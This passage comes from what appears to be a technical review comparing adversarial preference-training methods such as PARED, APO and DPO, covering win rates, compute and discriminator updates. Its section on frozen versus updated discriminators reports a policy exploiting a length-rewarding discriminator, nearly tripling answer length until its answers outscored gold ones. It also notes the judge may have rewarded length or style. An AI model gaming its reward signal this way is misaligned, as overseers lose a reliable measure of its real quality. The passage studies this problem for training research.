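| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

For Qwen, fine-tuning followed by PARED scored highest, 3.8 points above fine-tuning followed by DPO. The 95% intervals overlap (83.0–88.2% and 78.9–84.7%). Treated as independent samples, the two results differ by slightly less than two standard errors, so the lead is suggestive but not conclusive. The judge never compared the two policies' answers directly. Fine-tuning also raised DPO's result by 35 points. The starting policy can therefore matter a lot, and its absence from the APO experiments is a serious gap.

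DPO and PARED had equal access to gold answers, but PARED used more computation. DPO took 250 steps and made one pass over its 4,000 pairs, with no sampling during training. PARED took 1,250 steps, in which the policy generated about 80,000 answers and the Gemma model rated each for helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO might have matched PARED with more steps, or with losing answers from the fine-tuned policy itself. DPO was at a further disadvantage in the Gemma experiment, where Qwen had written the losing answers.

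PARED also receives ratings from a much larger model, which DPO does not. The baseline that uses only the ratings helps separate their effect from the discriminator's. With Qwen, optimising the ratings directly made the fine-tuned policy worse, while PARED improved it, so it was useful to learn from the gold answers how to weigh the ratings. With Gemma, optimising the ratings directly beat PARED by 14 points, so a developer with access to the rating model would have done better without an adversary.

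It is also unclear what PARED's policy learned after fine-tuning. Qwen's fine-tuned answers were already hard to distinguish from gold ones by the eight numbers. During PARED training, the win rate rose even though the distance between the two distributions grew from 0.0075 to 0.0236 on the measure that Wiliński and colleagues used, so closer imitation of those numbers as a whole cannot explain the improvement. Answers also grew to about 650 tokens, against 530 for the gold answers, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have rewarded length or style.

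A separate experiment tested whether a discriminator can rank a policy's own answers, as a reward model must in any policy step. The discriminators scored the gold answer above one from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When they selected the best of 16 GPT-OSS answers to each prompt, the selected answer beat a randomly chosen one in 58.2% of decided comparisons. The 16 candidates were often similar, which limited the possible gain, but the discriminators were clearly better at identifying gold answers than at ranking the policy's.

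### Updating the discriminator against freezing it

Wiliński and colleagues also ran the control that APO's three-round experiment lacks. They fitted a discriminator once and either froze it or kept refitting it on the policy's new answers, with the same features, starting policy and number of training steps. They repeated this without the length feature. The results for Qwen were:

| Starting policy | Discriminator's features | Frozen | Updated |
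|---|---|---|---|
| Original | With length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned | With length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Updating the discriminator made a large difference in one case and almost none in two others. In the first case, the frozen discriminator gave longer answers higher scores, so the policy learned to write longer ones, and their average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, the discriminator ranked the policy's answers above the gold ones about 92% of the time. With updates, the discriminator could reduce how much it rewarded length as the policy's answers grew, and the average rose only from 553 to 648 tokens. The policy trained with updates beat the one trained without them in 84.2% of direct comparisons.

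Without the length feature, the policy lost its easiest exploit, and a frozen discriminator did about as well as an updated one. The gaps of 0.9 and 1.4 points are too small to distinguish from chance. Starting from the original policy, removing length appears to have helped more than updating the discriminator. However, the experimenters judged the two feature sets in separate batches, so figures from different sets are only roughly comparable.

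The updates therefore helped by correcting a particular fault, which a developer who had noticed it could have removed by hand. Removing a fault by hand is easy with eight named features but much harder with a large neural reward model, which may treat length as a sign of quality in ways that nobody can simply delete. Continued updates are most useful for such models because they protect against faults the developer doesn't know about.

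But PARED's frozen discriminator, like GAD's, is a weak baseline because it learned from one policy's answers and no human preferences. APO's preference term might make a frozen reward model harder to exploit, so updating it might help less. Tamber and colleagues also got slightly better policies from reward models trained on damaged answers than from an ordinary one, without updating the reward models during policy training.

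### How long the benefit lasts

Chu and colleagues warn that methods such as APO can cycle unstably, but they cite no measurement. APO's own results on this are mixed. The policy improved in all three rounds with a fresh reward model but not with a continuously trained one.

Wiliński and colleagues trained PARED for 1,250 steps with regular discriminator updates and observed no instability. Unlike a neural reward model, its discriminator is a regularised logistic regression, which has a single best solution for any dataset, wherever training starts. Refitting it is therefore like the fresh start that worked in APO, but without retraining a large model. Each fit gives half the weight to the initial data and half to answers from the last 30 steps and their matching gold answers. The initial data help the discriminator continue to detect the starting policy's faults, but a fault that appears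 and disappears midway through training could still return.

A discriminator with 45 parameters also has little capacity to memorise answers. Damani and colleagues saw training swing between long and short stories when their discriminator read the full text, so PARED's stability may not carry over to APO's reward model. GAD's discriminator also read text but stayed stable for a whole run, while RARO needed a store of old answers to avoid cycling.

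Comparing the methods by number of updates can also be misleading. PARED's policy trained on about 20,000 prompts in its entire run, counting repeats, which is less than a third of the 66,000 in a single round of APO. APO's policy therefore trains on far more data before its reward model is updated. More frequent updates would catch exploits earlier, but retraining a 7-billion-parameter reward model from scratch for every batch would take far too much compute. Continuing from the previous reward model takes less, but that approach failed in APO's experiments.

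The number of useful rounds differs across related methods. SPIN had lost most of its gain by the third round, while SPAC was still improving slightly. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, gains flattened after three rounds even with new labels in each round, so a plateau at that point would not necessarily mean that the adversary had failed. Nobody has published results for APO beyond the third round.
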